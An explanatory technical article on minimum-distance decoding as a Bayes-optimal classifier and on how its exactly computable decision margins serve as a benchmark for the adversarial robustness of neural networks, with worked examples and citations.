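# Minimum-distance decoders as Bayes-optimal classifiers and as benchmarks for adversarial robustness

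## What is a minimum-distance decoder, and how can it be a yardstick for a neural network?

A minimum-distance decoder works out which of several known signals produced a noisy measurement by choosing the signal nearest to it. Communication engineers use it to recover messages from noisy transmissions. The same rule can act as a classifier, which assigns an input such as a photograph or a sound recording to one of a fixed list of classes. On some artificial data, no other classifier makes fewer errors, and we can calculate the exact size of the smallest disturbance that changes the decoder's output with a little algebra.

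This makes the rule useful for judging neural networks. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) describes how networks stay accurate in very noisy conditions, yet a carefully chosen change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers have not settled on an explanation from among several competing ones. Part of the difficulty is knowing how much sensitivity to expect from any classifier on the same task.

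### Codewords, noise and decision regions

Suppose a sender wants to transmit one of M messages. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of codewords c₁, …, c_M, one for each message. Each codeword is a vector with d coordinates, for instance d voltages sent one after another. The sender transmits cᵢ, the channel (a cable, say, or a stretch of air) adds noise n, and the receiver observes

y = cᵢ + n.

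In the standard model, each coordinate of n is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Engineers call this isotropic Gaussian noise because it is equally strong in every direction. The receiver knows the codewords and y but not i. The minimum-distance decoder outputs the i that minimizes the Euclidean distance ‖y − cᵢ‖. With this noise and equally likely messages, no other rule has a lower probability of error. *Performance of small signal sets*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, gives the short proof.

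Three codewords in the plane are enough to see how the rule works. Put c₁ at (0, 0), c₂ at (4, 0) and c₃ at (0, 6), and let three different points arrive at the receiver:

| Received point | Distance to c₁ | Distance to c₂ | Distance to c₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1) | 1.80 | 2.69 | 5.22 | 1 |
| (2.5, 1) | 2.69 | 1.80 | 5.59 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 4.12 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 3 |

The first two points are only one unit apart, but they lie on opposite sides of the vertical line halfway between c₁ and c₂. Every point to the left of that line is nearer to c₁ than to c₂. Similarly, every point below the horizontal line at height 3 is nearer to c₁ than to c₃. The decoder therefore outputs 1 for every point whose first coordinate is below 2 and whose second is below 3. A third line starts at (2, 3), where the other two cross, and rises to the right with a slope of two thirds. It divides the rest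 of the plane between c₂ and c₃.

The points that the decoder maps to a given codeword form that codeword's decision region, or Voronoi cell. The construction is the same with more codewords and more coordinates. For each pair of codewords, a flat surface cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. A codeword's region is the set of points on its side of every surface that separates it from another codeword. The regions are convex, with flat faces, and together they fill the space. The decoder's choice on a boundary does not matter, because continuous noise lands there with probability zero.

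The decoder makes an error when the noise carries y out of the region of the codeword that the sender transmitted. Suppose σ = 1 and the sender transmits c₁. An error then requires the noise to push the first coordinate past 2, with probability 2.3%, or the second past 3, with probability 0.1%. The decoder gets about 2.4% of these transmissions wrong.

### From decoder to classifier

Decoding differs from classification in machine learning mostly in vocabulary. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Detection, coding, and decoding*, a chapter from another course, treats detection, hypothesis testing and decoding as synonyms. Its examples include a radar operator looking for a target and a medical test for a disease. In each case, someone observes data and must decide which hypothesis from a finite list produced them.

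In classification, the codeword corresponds to the centre of a class, which is the average input of that class. The noise corresponds to the variation within the class, such as the differences in slant and stroke thickness between one handwritten 7 and the average 7. The decoder corresponds to the classifier, and its probability of error is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from the data. A classifier is Bayes-optimal for a distribution if it reaches the lowest possible error on that distribution. The minimum-distance decoder is Bayes-optimal when the classes are equally likely and each consists of a fixed centre plus isotropic Gaussian noise of the same strength.

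Xie and colleagues draw the parallel in detail and note its limits. An engineer who designs a radio link chooses the codewords and can place them far apart, but physics determines what a spoken sentence sounds like. A sentence also has no single codeword, because its sound depends on the speaker's pitch, accent, loudness and mood as well as on the text. Xie and colleagues therefore give each label a set of codewords, one for every combination of such nuisance parameters, and assume that codewords with different labels lie at least 2r₀ apart for some positive r₀. Under that assumption, an ideal classifier exists that labels every noise-free input correctly. The simplest version of this model, with one centre per class, has the easiest geometry to work out but does not much resemble speech or photographs.

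### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a vector e that someone adds to an input x to change the classifier's output. Whether e counts as small depends on the norm used to measure its length. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The maximum-coordinate norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Take an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 adds a faint haze, with a maximum-coordinate norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8. Turning a single black pixel white has a norm of 1 on both measures. The haze is therefore the larger perturbation by the Euclidean norm but the smaller one by the maximum-coordinate norm. Minimum-distance decoding usually uses Euclidean distance, so the Euclidean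 norm is the natural one for comparisons with it.

The decision margin of a classifier f at an input x is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its output:

margin(x) = min ‖e‖ subject to f(x + e) ≠ f(x).

Strictly, the margin is the greatest lower bound on the length of a push that changes the output, since the output may change only just beyond the boundary. At c₁ in the example, the margin is 2. A push to the right of just over 2 crosses into the region of c₂. A push upwards has to exceed 3 to change the output, and no push to the left changes it.

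A margin describes a single input, while robust error describes the whole distribution. The robust error at radius ε is the probability that some perturbation of length at most ε makes the classifier wrong. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong count too, since the zero perturbation is allowed, so robust error is never below ordinary error. In the earlier example, where inputs are scattered around c₁ with σ = 1, an attacker limited to perturbations of length ε can make the decoder wrong on any input closer than ε to one of the two boundary lines. The decoder is Bayes-optimal here, but its error still rises from 2.4% without an attacker to 7.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 17.8% at a radius of 1.

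### Random noise and worst-case errors

Coding theorists have distinguished accidental from deliberate disturbance since their field began. *Bridging Shannon and Hamming* (Guruswami, 2010) describes the two classic models for sending n bits over a channel. In Claude Shannon's model, the channel flips each bit independently with probability p. In Richard Hamming's model, the channel may flip any bits, up to a fraction p of them, and the code must withstand the worst pattern. Distance here means Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two words differ.

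The two models allow very different rates of communication. Shannon's model allows reliable transmission at any rate up to 1 − H(p) message bits per transmitted bit, where H is the binary entropy function. This limit is about 0.19 at p = 1/4. Guruswami and Smith (2010) note in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* that the achievable rate under Hamming's model falls to zero asymptotically once p reaches 1/4. This is because a code can correct every pattern of n/4 flips only if any two codewords differ in more than half of their positions, and very few binary words can all be that far apart.

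Guruswami and Smith also study channels between these extremes, and their results show that the adversary does its damage by fitting the error to the transmitted word. If the channel can choose any error pattern up to the limit based on the code but not on the transmitted word, the sender can achieve Shannon's rate again by randomising the encoding. But if the errors can also depend on the word, even when the channel reads it only one bit at a time, they prove that above p = 1/4 no single code lets the receiver recover a unique message at any positive rate against all such channels.

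An attacker on a classifier is in much the same position. A random perturbation has a fixed length and a random direction, while a worst-case perturbation points towards the nearest boundary. In two dimensions the difference is modest. From c₁, about a fifth of all perturbations of length 2.5 cross into the region of c₂. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, and only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length points towards a given flat boundary. A random perturbation therefore has to be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case one to reach the boundary, or 28 times as long for an image of 784 pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) proved that the two kinds of robustness differ by a factor proportional to √d for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat.

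Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* that the high-dimensional gap between tolerance to random noise and tolerance to attacks is not specific to networks, because almost every classifier shows it, including theoretically optimal ones. The minimum-distance decoder shows it too, since its boundaries are flat. The gap alone is therefore not evidence that a network is unusually fragile. Testing that requires comparing the network's worst case with the worst case of a better classifier.

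### The decoder as a reference

Here, a benchmark is a reference classifier whose margin one can compute, rather than a test set of labelled examples, as is usual in machine learning. A researcher picks a distribution, trains a network on data drawn from it, and measures the network's margin at some input. Dividing that margin by the optimal decoder's margin at the same input gives the robustness ratio. If a network trained on the three-point example had a margin of 0.5 at c₁, its ratio there would be 0.25.

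The denominator is needed because a small margin is evidence of a defect only if a larger one was possible. If two inputs with different correct labels are a distance D apart, any classifier that is right at both must change its output somewhere on the straight line between them, and that point is within D/2 of at least one of them. So no classifier can have a margin above D/2 at both inputs. Since c₁ and c₂ are 4 apart, a margin of 2 at each is the most that any classifier can guarantee, and the decoder provides it. A network with margins of 0.5 at both has only a quarter of that. If the two points were only 1 apart, 0.5 would be the best possible margin at both, and the fragility would be due to the task rather than the network.

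Other researchers have turned this reasoning into limits for whole distributions. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the smallest loss that any classifier can reach under attack when there are two classes. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. If an attacker can move two inputs from opposite classes to the same point, every classifier will be wrong about at least one of them, so the more such pairs the data contain, the higher the unavoidable loss. They then measure how far robustly trained networks fall short of this limit on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also derives bounds that depend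 on the geometry of the classes and hold for every classifier.

A limit of this kind gives the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve. The minimum-distance decoder is an actual classifier with a margin at every input, so a researcher can compare it with a network point by point. This requires knowing the data distribution, which in practice usually means having invented it. The decoder also may not be the best reference, because it is optimal against random noise, and the rule with the fewest ordinary errors need not have the lowest robust error.

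The comparison became prominent when Gao and colleagues argued at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 that a network's margin can be as small as 1/√d of an optimal classifier's. If so, networks can fall further behind the optimum as the number of input coordinates, d, grows. Fawzi and Fawzi found a similar factor, but they compared random with worst-case perturbation for the same classifier, whereas Gao and colleagues compare two classifiers, each under its own worst-case perturbation.

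## When is choosing the nearest centre the Bayes-optimal decision?

Choosing the nearest centre is Bayes-optimal when the classes are equally likely and each has one centre and the same isotropic Gaussian noise. A short derivation shows why and gives the best rule when one of these conditions fails.

### From probabilities to distances

Suppose class i occurs with probability πᵢ, called its prior. An input x arrives and a classifier has to name one class. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is the probability of class i given x:

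P(i | x) = πᵢ p(x | i) / p(x).

Here p(x | i) is the density at x of inputs from class i, and p(x) is the density of all inputs together. A classifier that outputs i at x is right with probability P(i | x), so the best output at x is the class with the largest posterior, which is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) rule. The MIT OpenCourseWare chapter on detection proves that this rule is optimal by showing that it is at least as likely to be right as any other rule at every x, and therefore also on average over all x. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, state the two-class result for every classifier that is a Borel function, a condition that excludes only functions too irregular to matter in practice. Neural networks satisfy this condition, so no network, however large, can have a lower error than the MAP rule.

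Nothing so far depends on the type of noise. With isotropic Gaussian noise, the density of class i falls with the squared distance from its centre:

p(x | i) ∝ exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

The constant of proportionality is the same for every class, and so is p(x), so neither affects which posterior is largest. Taking logarithms keeps the order of the posteriors and leaves

ln πᵢ − ‖x − cᵢ‖² / 2σ².

Multiplying by −2σ² turns the largest value into the smallest. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore outputs the class that minimises

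‖x − cᵢ‖² − 2σ² ln πᵢ.

If the priors are equal, the second term is the same for every class and only the distance matters. Lecture slides by Modiano (2009) use the same derivation for any number of signals, and he calls the result minimum distance decoding. The noise variance drops out along with the priors, so the decision rule depends on the noise strength only when the priors are unequal.

### The same rule as a set of linear scores

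Expanding the squared distance gives ‖x‖² − 2cᵢ·x + ‖cᵢ‖², where cᵢ·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising

cᵢ·x − ‖cᵢ‖²/2.

Unequal priors add σ² ln πᵢ to the score of class i. Either way, each score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, and the classifier picks the class with the largest score.

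For the three codewords used earlier, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), the scores are 0, 4x₁ − 8 and 6x₂ − 18. The received point (1, 4) scores 0, −4 and 6, so the decoder outputs 3, as it did when we compared distances. Subtracting the constant ‖cᵢ‖²/2 keeps the decoder from favouring codewords merely because they are long. Without it, the point (1.5, 1) would score 0, 6 and 6, and the decoder would not choose c₁, even though c₁ is the nearest codeword. If all codewords have the same length, the constant cancels and the decoder can choose the largest dot product.

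The linear form also shows how little of the input the decision uses. With two centres, the difference between the scores is (c₁ − c₂)·x plus a constant, so only the component of x along the line between the centres matters. Noise at right angles to that line cancels out of the comparison, a result MIT OpenCourseWare calls the theorem of irrelevance. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a documentation page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the version for K classes. K centres lie in a flat subspace of at most K − 1 dimensions, and projecting the input onto that subspace does not change which centre is nearest. With ten centres and 784-pixel images, the decision depends on at most nine numbers computed from each image.

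### Unequal priors

If two equally likely classes have centres at −2 and +2 on a line, with Gaussian noise of σ = 1, the boundary is at 0. An error occurs when the noise moves a point more than 2 towards the other centre, which has probability Φ(−2), or about 2.3%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For centres a distance D apart, the error probability is Φ(−D/(2σ)). It does not depend on the number of coordinates, because only noise along the line joining the centres affects the decision.

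Now suppose the class at −2 has a prior of 0.9 and the class at +2 a prior of 0.1. At a distance t to the right of the midpoint, the density of the right-hand class is e⁴ᵗ times that of the left-hand class. The posteriors are equal where this ratio is 9, because the left-hand class has nine times the prior. The boundary moves by ln 9 / 4, about 0.55, towards the rarer class. In general it moves by σ² ln(π₁/π₂)/D.

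The Bayes-optimal classifier's overall error falls to 1.2%, while the nearest-centre rule's error stays at 2.3% whatever the priors. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, note that for two Gaussian classes the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier improves as the priors move away from one half. But here its error on the rarer class rises to 7.3%, while its error on the common class falls to 0.5%.

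That may be the wrong trade if some errors do more harm than others. MIT OpenCourseWare points out that a test that misses a treatable but deadly disease does more harm than one that raises a false alarm. Minimising expected loss instead of the number of errors changes only the position of the boundary. In the example, if the loss from mislabelling the rarer class were nine times as large, the boundary would return to the midpoint. Engineers also often assume equal priors when they do not know the true ones.

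The priors matter more when the noise is strong. With σ = 2 and the same priors, the boundary moves by 2.2, past the centre of the rarer class. The Bayes-optimal classifier then mislabels the most typical input of that class, because the input is too weak as evidence for the rarer class to outweigh the priors.

### Noise that differs between directions

Measurements rarely vary by the same amount in every direction. Suppose the noise is still Gaussian and still the same for every class, but has covariance matrix Σ, a table of the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The derivation goes through as before, with the squared distance replaced by

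(x − cᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − cᵢ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the noise is strong. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the result is the same if the data are first rotated and rescaled to make the noise isotropic, and the nearest centre is then chosen by Euclidean distance. The boundaries are still flat, but they are not necessarily perpendicular to the lines between the centres.

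The ordinary nearest-centre rule can make many more errors than the Mahalanobis rule. For example, two equally likely classes might have centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The ordinary rule classifies by the sign of x₁ + x₂, so the noisier second coordinate counts as much as the first, and it gets 16.6% of inputs wrong. The Mahalanobis rule gives the second coordinate a sixteenth of the weight of the first and gets 2.0% wrong. This is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the centres, here 4.12.

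Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state this formula for the lowest error. However, for centres at μ and −μ with a general covariance, they give the Bayes-optimal rule as the sign of μ·x. This is the nearest-centre rule, which made 16.6% errors in the example. It is optimal when the noise is isotropic or when the line between the centres runs along a principal axis of the noise. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the weights for the general case as Σ⁻¹μ. A theorem that Dan and colleagues restate from Bhagoji and colleagues reduces to the same weights when there is no attacker. These weights are optimal against random noise but may not be optimal against an attacker.

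Variation within a class of images is probably very far from isotropic. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that the 784-pixel digits of MNIST have an intrinsic dimension of about 14, and that the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 coordinates, have one of about 35. They model such data by drawing points from isotropic Gaussian clusters in a low-dimensional space and mapping them into a high-dimensional one. Some directions in the larger space then have no noise, so Σ has no ordinary inverse and the optimal rule uses a generalised inverse. If the mapping also applies a known increasing function to every coordinate, the optimal rule first has to invert that function.

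### Noise that differs between classes

Lall's *Detection* (2015) sets up the more general problem in which every class has its own mean, covariance and prior. The terms that are quadratic in x then no longer cancel between classes, so the boundaries become curved, which is why scikit-learn calls the method quadratic discriminant analysis. The rule also subtracts half the logarithm of the determinant of each class's covariance matrix from that class's score, because a class that spreads over a larger volume has a lower density at its centre.

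A one-dimensional example shows how far the optimal rule can depart from choosing the nearest centre. Suppose two Gaussian classes are equally likely, one centred at 0 with σ = 1 and the other at 4 with σ = 2. The optimal rule assigns the interval from −4.33 to 1.66 to the first class and everything else to the second. An input at −5 is 5 away from the first centre and 9 away from the second, yet the odds favour the second class by more than five to one. The input is 5 standard deviations from the first centre but only 4.5 from the second, and this difference outweighs the lower peak density that comes with the second class's greater spread.

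In many dimensions, two classes with different σ can be separated even when their centres coincide. Suppose two classes of 784-coordinate inputs have the same centre, with σ = 1 for one and σ = 1.1 for the other. The nearest-centre rule is then no better than guessing. But the distance of an input from the centre is almost always close to 28 for the first class and 30.8 for the second, so a rule that separates the classes by a sphere around the centre misclassifies only about 3% of inputs.

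### Noise that is not Gaussian

Squared distance enters the derivation only because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is a negative square. Iowa State University's course notes *Detection and Estimation Theory* write the log-likelihood ratio for independent noise of any known density as a sum over coordinates. For our problem with equal priors, the best rule chooses the centre cᵢ that maximises the sum of ln p(xⱼ − cᵢⱼ) over the coordinates j, where p is the noise density in one coordinate.

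Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|n|/b), where b sets its scale, so the best rule minimises the sum of absolute differences. This rule can choose a different centre from the Gaussian rule, which minimises Euclidean distance. For example, with centres c₁ = (0, 0) and c₂ = (5, 2) and a received point (2, 2), the Euclidean distances are 2.83 to c₁ and 3 to c₂, so the Gaussian rule chooses c₁. The sums of absolute differences are 4 and 3, so the Laplace rule chooses c₂. Large deviations are more common under Laplace noise than under Gaussian noise, which makes a single error of 3 more plausible than two errors of 2.

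If the noise in each coordinate is uniform between −a and a, every centre within a of the input in every coordinate is equally likely, and the rest are impossible. Choosing the centre with the smallest maximum-coordinate distance is therefore optimal, but so is choosing any other possible centre.

In Shannon's model, where the channel flips each bit independently with probability p, a codeword of n bits at Hamming distance h from the received word produces it with probability

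pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ = (1 − p)ⁿ (p/(1 − p))ʰ.

If each bit flips independently with probability p, each extra flip needed to explain the received word multiplies a codeword's likelihood by p/(1 − p). When p is below one half, this factor is below 1, so the nearest codeword in Hamming distance is the best choice. With p = 0.1, for example, each extra flip divides the likelihood by 9. When p is above one half, the farthest codeword is the best choice. If flips are not independent, the nearest codeword may not be the best choice even when p is below one half. A scratch on a disc, for example, damages runs of neighbouring bits, so a long run of errors may be more likely than two isolated ones.

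The optimal rule also depends on what the decoder receives. Suppose a sender transmits either (1, 1, 1) or (−1, −1, −1) through Gaussian noise and the receiver observes (−0.1, −0.2, 1.5). The linear scores depend only on the sum of the coordinates, which is 1.2, so the minimum-distance decoder chooses (1, 1, 1). If the receiver first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, two of the three are −1, and the Hamming rule chooses (−1, −1, −1). Each rule is optimal for its own input, but rounding discards the information that the two negative values were close to zero.

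### Classes made of several clusters

Handwritten sevens come with and without a crossbar, so a single centre describes them badly. A better model gives the class several centres, with isotropic Gaussian noise around each. It is then tempting to find the nearest of all the centres and output the class it belongs to, but this is not exactly the Bayes-optimal rule. The density of a class is now a sum over its clusters. If all clusters are equally likely, the optimal classifier chooses the class with the largest value of

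Σⱼ exp(−‖x − cᵢⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where cᵢⱼ is the centre of cluster j in class i. The nearest-centre rule keeps only the largest term of each sum. It is still exactly optimal for naming the cluster. It can fail to be optimal for naming the class, because several moderately distant clusters of one class may together outweigh a single nearer cluster of another.

Radio engineers have studied this problem in detail, because a transmitter often encodes several bits as one of M voltage levels. Each value of a given bit then corresponds to half of the levels, so deciding that bit is a two-class problem with M/2 clusters per class. According to *General BER Expression for One-Dimensional Constellations* (2012), choosing the nearest level minimises errors in the level, but minimising errors in the bits requires the exact calculation. *On the Exact BER of Bit-Wise Demodulators for One-Dimensional Constellations*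 (Ivanov, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) derives the exact boundaries for four levels and for the most common ways of labelling eight.

Take four equally likely levels at −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the two inner levels in one class and the two outer levels in the other. The nearest-centre rule puts its boundaries at −2 and 2 whatever the noise. The formula from Ivanov and colleagues gives the optimal positions, from which the error rates follow:

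| σ | Optimal boundary (and its mirror image) | Error of nearest-centre rule | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2.01 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.46 | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| 3 | 3.29 | 42.5% | 41.0% |

At σ = 2, an input at 2.2 is nearer to 3 than to 1, but the optimal rule assigns it to the inner class because the level at −1 could also have produced it. At σ = 3, the optimal boundary lies beyond the outer level at 3. The nearest-centre rule still makes only 1.5 percentage points more errors, because the two classes are almost equally likely for most of the inputs on which the rules differ.

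The optimal rule can also have fewer boundaries than the nearest-centre rule. With eight levels that alternate between the two classes, the nearest-centre rule always has seven boundaries. Ivanov and colleagues show that the optimal rule also has seven when the signal is strong, but neighbouring boundaries merge as the noise grows, leaving three and eventually one. As the noise shrinks, all the optimal boundaries they derive tend to the midpoints between levels. In their numerical results for eight levels, the two rules have practically the same bit error rate whenever that rate is below 10%. When the signal is very weak, the nearest-centre rule can need a signal several decibels stronger to match the optimal rule. If the four lowest levels form one class and the four highest the other, the two rules are identical at every noise level, because symmetry puts the only boundary in the middle.

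These results are for a few clusters on a line, but a class of images or sounds might need many more. Suppose every class has N equally likely clusters. The sum for a class is at least its largest term and at most N times that term, so its logarithm exceeds that of the largest term by at most ln N. The two rules can therefore disagree only if the squared distances from the input to the nearest cluster of each class differ by at most 2σ² ln N. If those two clusters are a distance D apart, the rules can disagree only when the input lies within σ² ln N / D of the surface halfway between them. This bound has the same form as the shift caused by unequal priors, with N in place of the ratio of the priors.

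Because N enters only through its logarithm, the separation between clusters matters much more than their number. In the speech model of Xie and colleagues, twenty nuisance parameters with two settings each would give about a million codewords per label, so ln N would be about 13.9. At D = 10σ, the two rules could disagree on inputs within 1.4σ of a boundary that lies 5σ from each codeword. At D = 40σ, they could disagree only within 0.35σ of a boundary that lies 20σ from each codeword.

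## How is the decision margin computed?

The boundary between two codewords is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle, and the length of that path depends only on a few distances. Suppose the decoder outputs i at an input x. For a rival codeword cⱼ, define the lead of cᵢ as

gⱼ(x) = ‖x − cⱼ‖² − ‖x − cᵢ‖².

The lead is positive where cᵢ is nearer than cⱼ and zero on the boundary. Adding a perturbation e to x changes it by 2(cᵢ − cⱼ)·e, because the quadratic terms cancel. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so e can reduce the lead by at most 2‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖‖e‖, and it does so when it points in the direction from cᵢ to cⱼ. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore

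(‖x − cⱼ‖² − ‖x − cᵢ‖²) / (2‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖).

If x is the codeword cᵢ itself, its squared distance to cᵢ is zero and its squared distance to cⱼ is ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖², so the margin is half the distance between the two codewords.

### One codeword per label

When every codeword has its own label, the output changes as soon as any rival becomes nearer than cᵢ, so the margin is exactly the smallest of these distances over all rivals j. Some of the flat surfaces may not border the region of cᵢ, because a third codeword is nearer there. They do not affect the minimum, since a straight path from x to such a surface first leaves the region through a nearer one. When x is itself a codeword, the margin is half the distance to the nearest other codeword. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the same result for every classifier with linear scores, where the margin is the distance to the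 closest face of a polyhedron.

For the codewords (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6), the formula gives these distances:

| Input | Output | To boundary with c₁ | To boundary with c₂ | To boundary with c₃ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | – | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| (1.5, 1) | 1 | – | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 2) | 1 | – | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 4) | 3 | 1.00 | 1.39 | – | 1.00 |

At (1.5, 1), for example, the squared distances to c₁ and c₂ are 3.25 and 7.25, and dividing their difference of 4 by 2 × 4 gives 0.5. The minimum must be taken over all rivals because the second-nearest codeword doesn't always have the nearest boundary. At (0.8, 2), the second-nearest codeword is c₂, at a distance of 3.77 compared with 4.08 for c₃, but the boundary with c₃ is nearer.

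Unequal priors add σ² ln(πᵢ/πⱼ)/‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ to the distance to each boundary, the same boundary shift found earlier. The margin is still exactly the minimum of these distances over the other classes j.

### Several codewords per label

If several codewords share a label, moving from one of their regions to another does not change the output. Suppose label A has codewords at 0 and 2 on a line, label B has one at 4, and the input is 0. The output changes at 3, halfway between 2 and 4, so the margin is 3. Half the distance from 0 to the nearest other codeword is only 1, but the boundary there separates two codewords of A. Half the distance from 0 to 4 is 2, which is also too small because 2 is itself a codeword of A.

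Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, solve the general problem exactly. Their classifier treats every training example as a codeword, but the method works for any codebook. For each codeword cⱼ with a different label, they look for the shortest perturbation that brings x at least as near to cⱼ as to every codeword cₖ with the original label:

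minimise ‖e‖² subject to (cⱼ − cₖ)·e ≥ (‖x − cⱼ‖² − ‖x − cₖ‖²)/2 for every such k.

This is a quadratic programme, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Codewords with other labels need no constraints, because if one of them is nearer than cⱼ, the output has still changed. The margin is the length of the shortest solution over all j.

A computer can solve these programmes in polynomial time, whereas constructing the full Voronoi diagram takes time that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. In 100 subproblems on MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that on average only about 50 of the 7,600 constraints were active at the solution. Their algorithm exploits this and also skips any codeword that a quick bound shows to be too far away to matter.

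Keeping only one constraint per programme gives a quick lower bound on the margin. For each cⱼ, we take the largest distance from x to a boundary between cⱼ and a codeword of the original label. The bound is the smallest of these values over j. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, add a test for when it is exact. If the perturbed point that attains the bound also satisfies all the other constraints, the bound equals the margin and no programme has to be solved. They report that this happens often in practice.

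An even simpler bound uses only two distances:

(distance to nearest codeword of another label − distance to nearest codeword of the same label) / 2.

A perturbation of length r can bring x closer to one codeword by at most r and take it further from another by at most r, so it can close a gap of at most 2r between the two distances. This argument needs only the triangle inequality, and Voráček and Hein use it for distance measures whose decision boundaries are not flat.

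The three calculations give different results when label A has codewords at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), label B has one at (0, 4), and the input is at (0, 0). The half-difference bound is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. For each codeword of A, the line equidistant from it and B's codeword is 0.7 from the input, but at the nearest point on each line, the other codeword of A is still nearer than B's. The solution to the quadratic programme is the point where the two lines meet, (0, 0.875), so the margin is 0.875.

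The half-difference bound can be much too low when x is far from the line segment joining two codewords. If a is the distance from x to the codeword of its own label, b is the distance to the other codeword, and D is the distance between the codewords, then the exact distance from x to their boundary is (b² − a²)/(2D). This equals the half-difference (b − a)/2 multiplied by (a + b)/D. The factor (a + b)/D is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and noise in many dimensions makes it large. With 784 coordinates, σ = 1 and D = 10, a typical input is about 28 from its own codeword and 29.7 from the other, so the half-difference is 0.87, while the distance to the boundary is 5.

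Searching along straight lines towards codewords of other labels, as an earlier attack did, has the opposite fault. Wang and colleagues show that it can overestimate the margin by any factor. If the only codewords are (0, 0) and (4, 0), the input (1.9, 10) is 0.1 from the boundary, but the distance to the boundary along the line towards (4, 0) is 0.49.

### Maximum-coordinate perturbations

Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to t, as with the faint haze over an image described earlier. The largest possible reduction of the lead is then 2t times the sum of the absolute differences between the codewords. The attacker achieves it by moving every coordinate by t towards cⱼ. The distance to the boundary becomes

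(‖x − cⱼ‖² − ‖x − cᵢ‖²) / (2 Σₖ |cᵢₖ − cⱼₖ|),

where k runs over the coordinates. The decoder still uses Euclidean distance, and only the measure of the perturbation has changed. With one codeword per label, the minimum over rivals is still exact. With several, the quadratic programme becomes a linear one.

Two decoders with the same Euclidean margin can have very different maximum-coordinate margins. If two centres differ by 0.1 in each of 784 pixels, the Euclidean margin at either centre is 1.4 and the maximum-coordinate margin is 0.05. If they differ by 1 in each of eight pixels, the Euclidean margin is 1.41 but the maximum-coordinate margin is 0.5. The maximum-coordinate margin is smaller in the first case because the attacker can combine small changes to many pixels.

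Pixel brightness is also limited, and the shortest perturbation may require making a pixel darker than black. Voráček and Hein restrict the search to valid images, which can only increase the margin.

They also prove that these calculations are easy largely because the decoder uses Euclidean distance. With this decoder and several codewords per label, the calculations take polynomial time whether perturbations are measured by Euclidean length, largest change or total absolute change. For a decoder that minimises the sum of absolute differences, which is optimal for Laplace noise, even the Euclidean distance to the boundary between two codewords is NP-hard to compute. This means that no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

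### Boundaries set by a covariance matrix

When the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the optimal boundary has weights Σ⁻¹(cᵢ − cⱼ). The Euclidean distance to it is

[(x − cⱼ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − cⱼ) − (x − cᵢ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − cᵢ)] / (2‖Σ⁻¹(cᵢ − cⱼ)‖).

In the earlier example, with centres at (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and standard deviations of 1 and 4, this gives a margin of 2.12 at either centre. The ordinary nearest-centre rule has a margin of 2.83 there but makes eight times as many errors.

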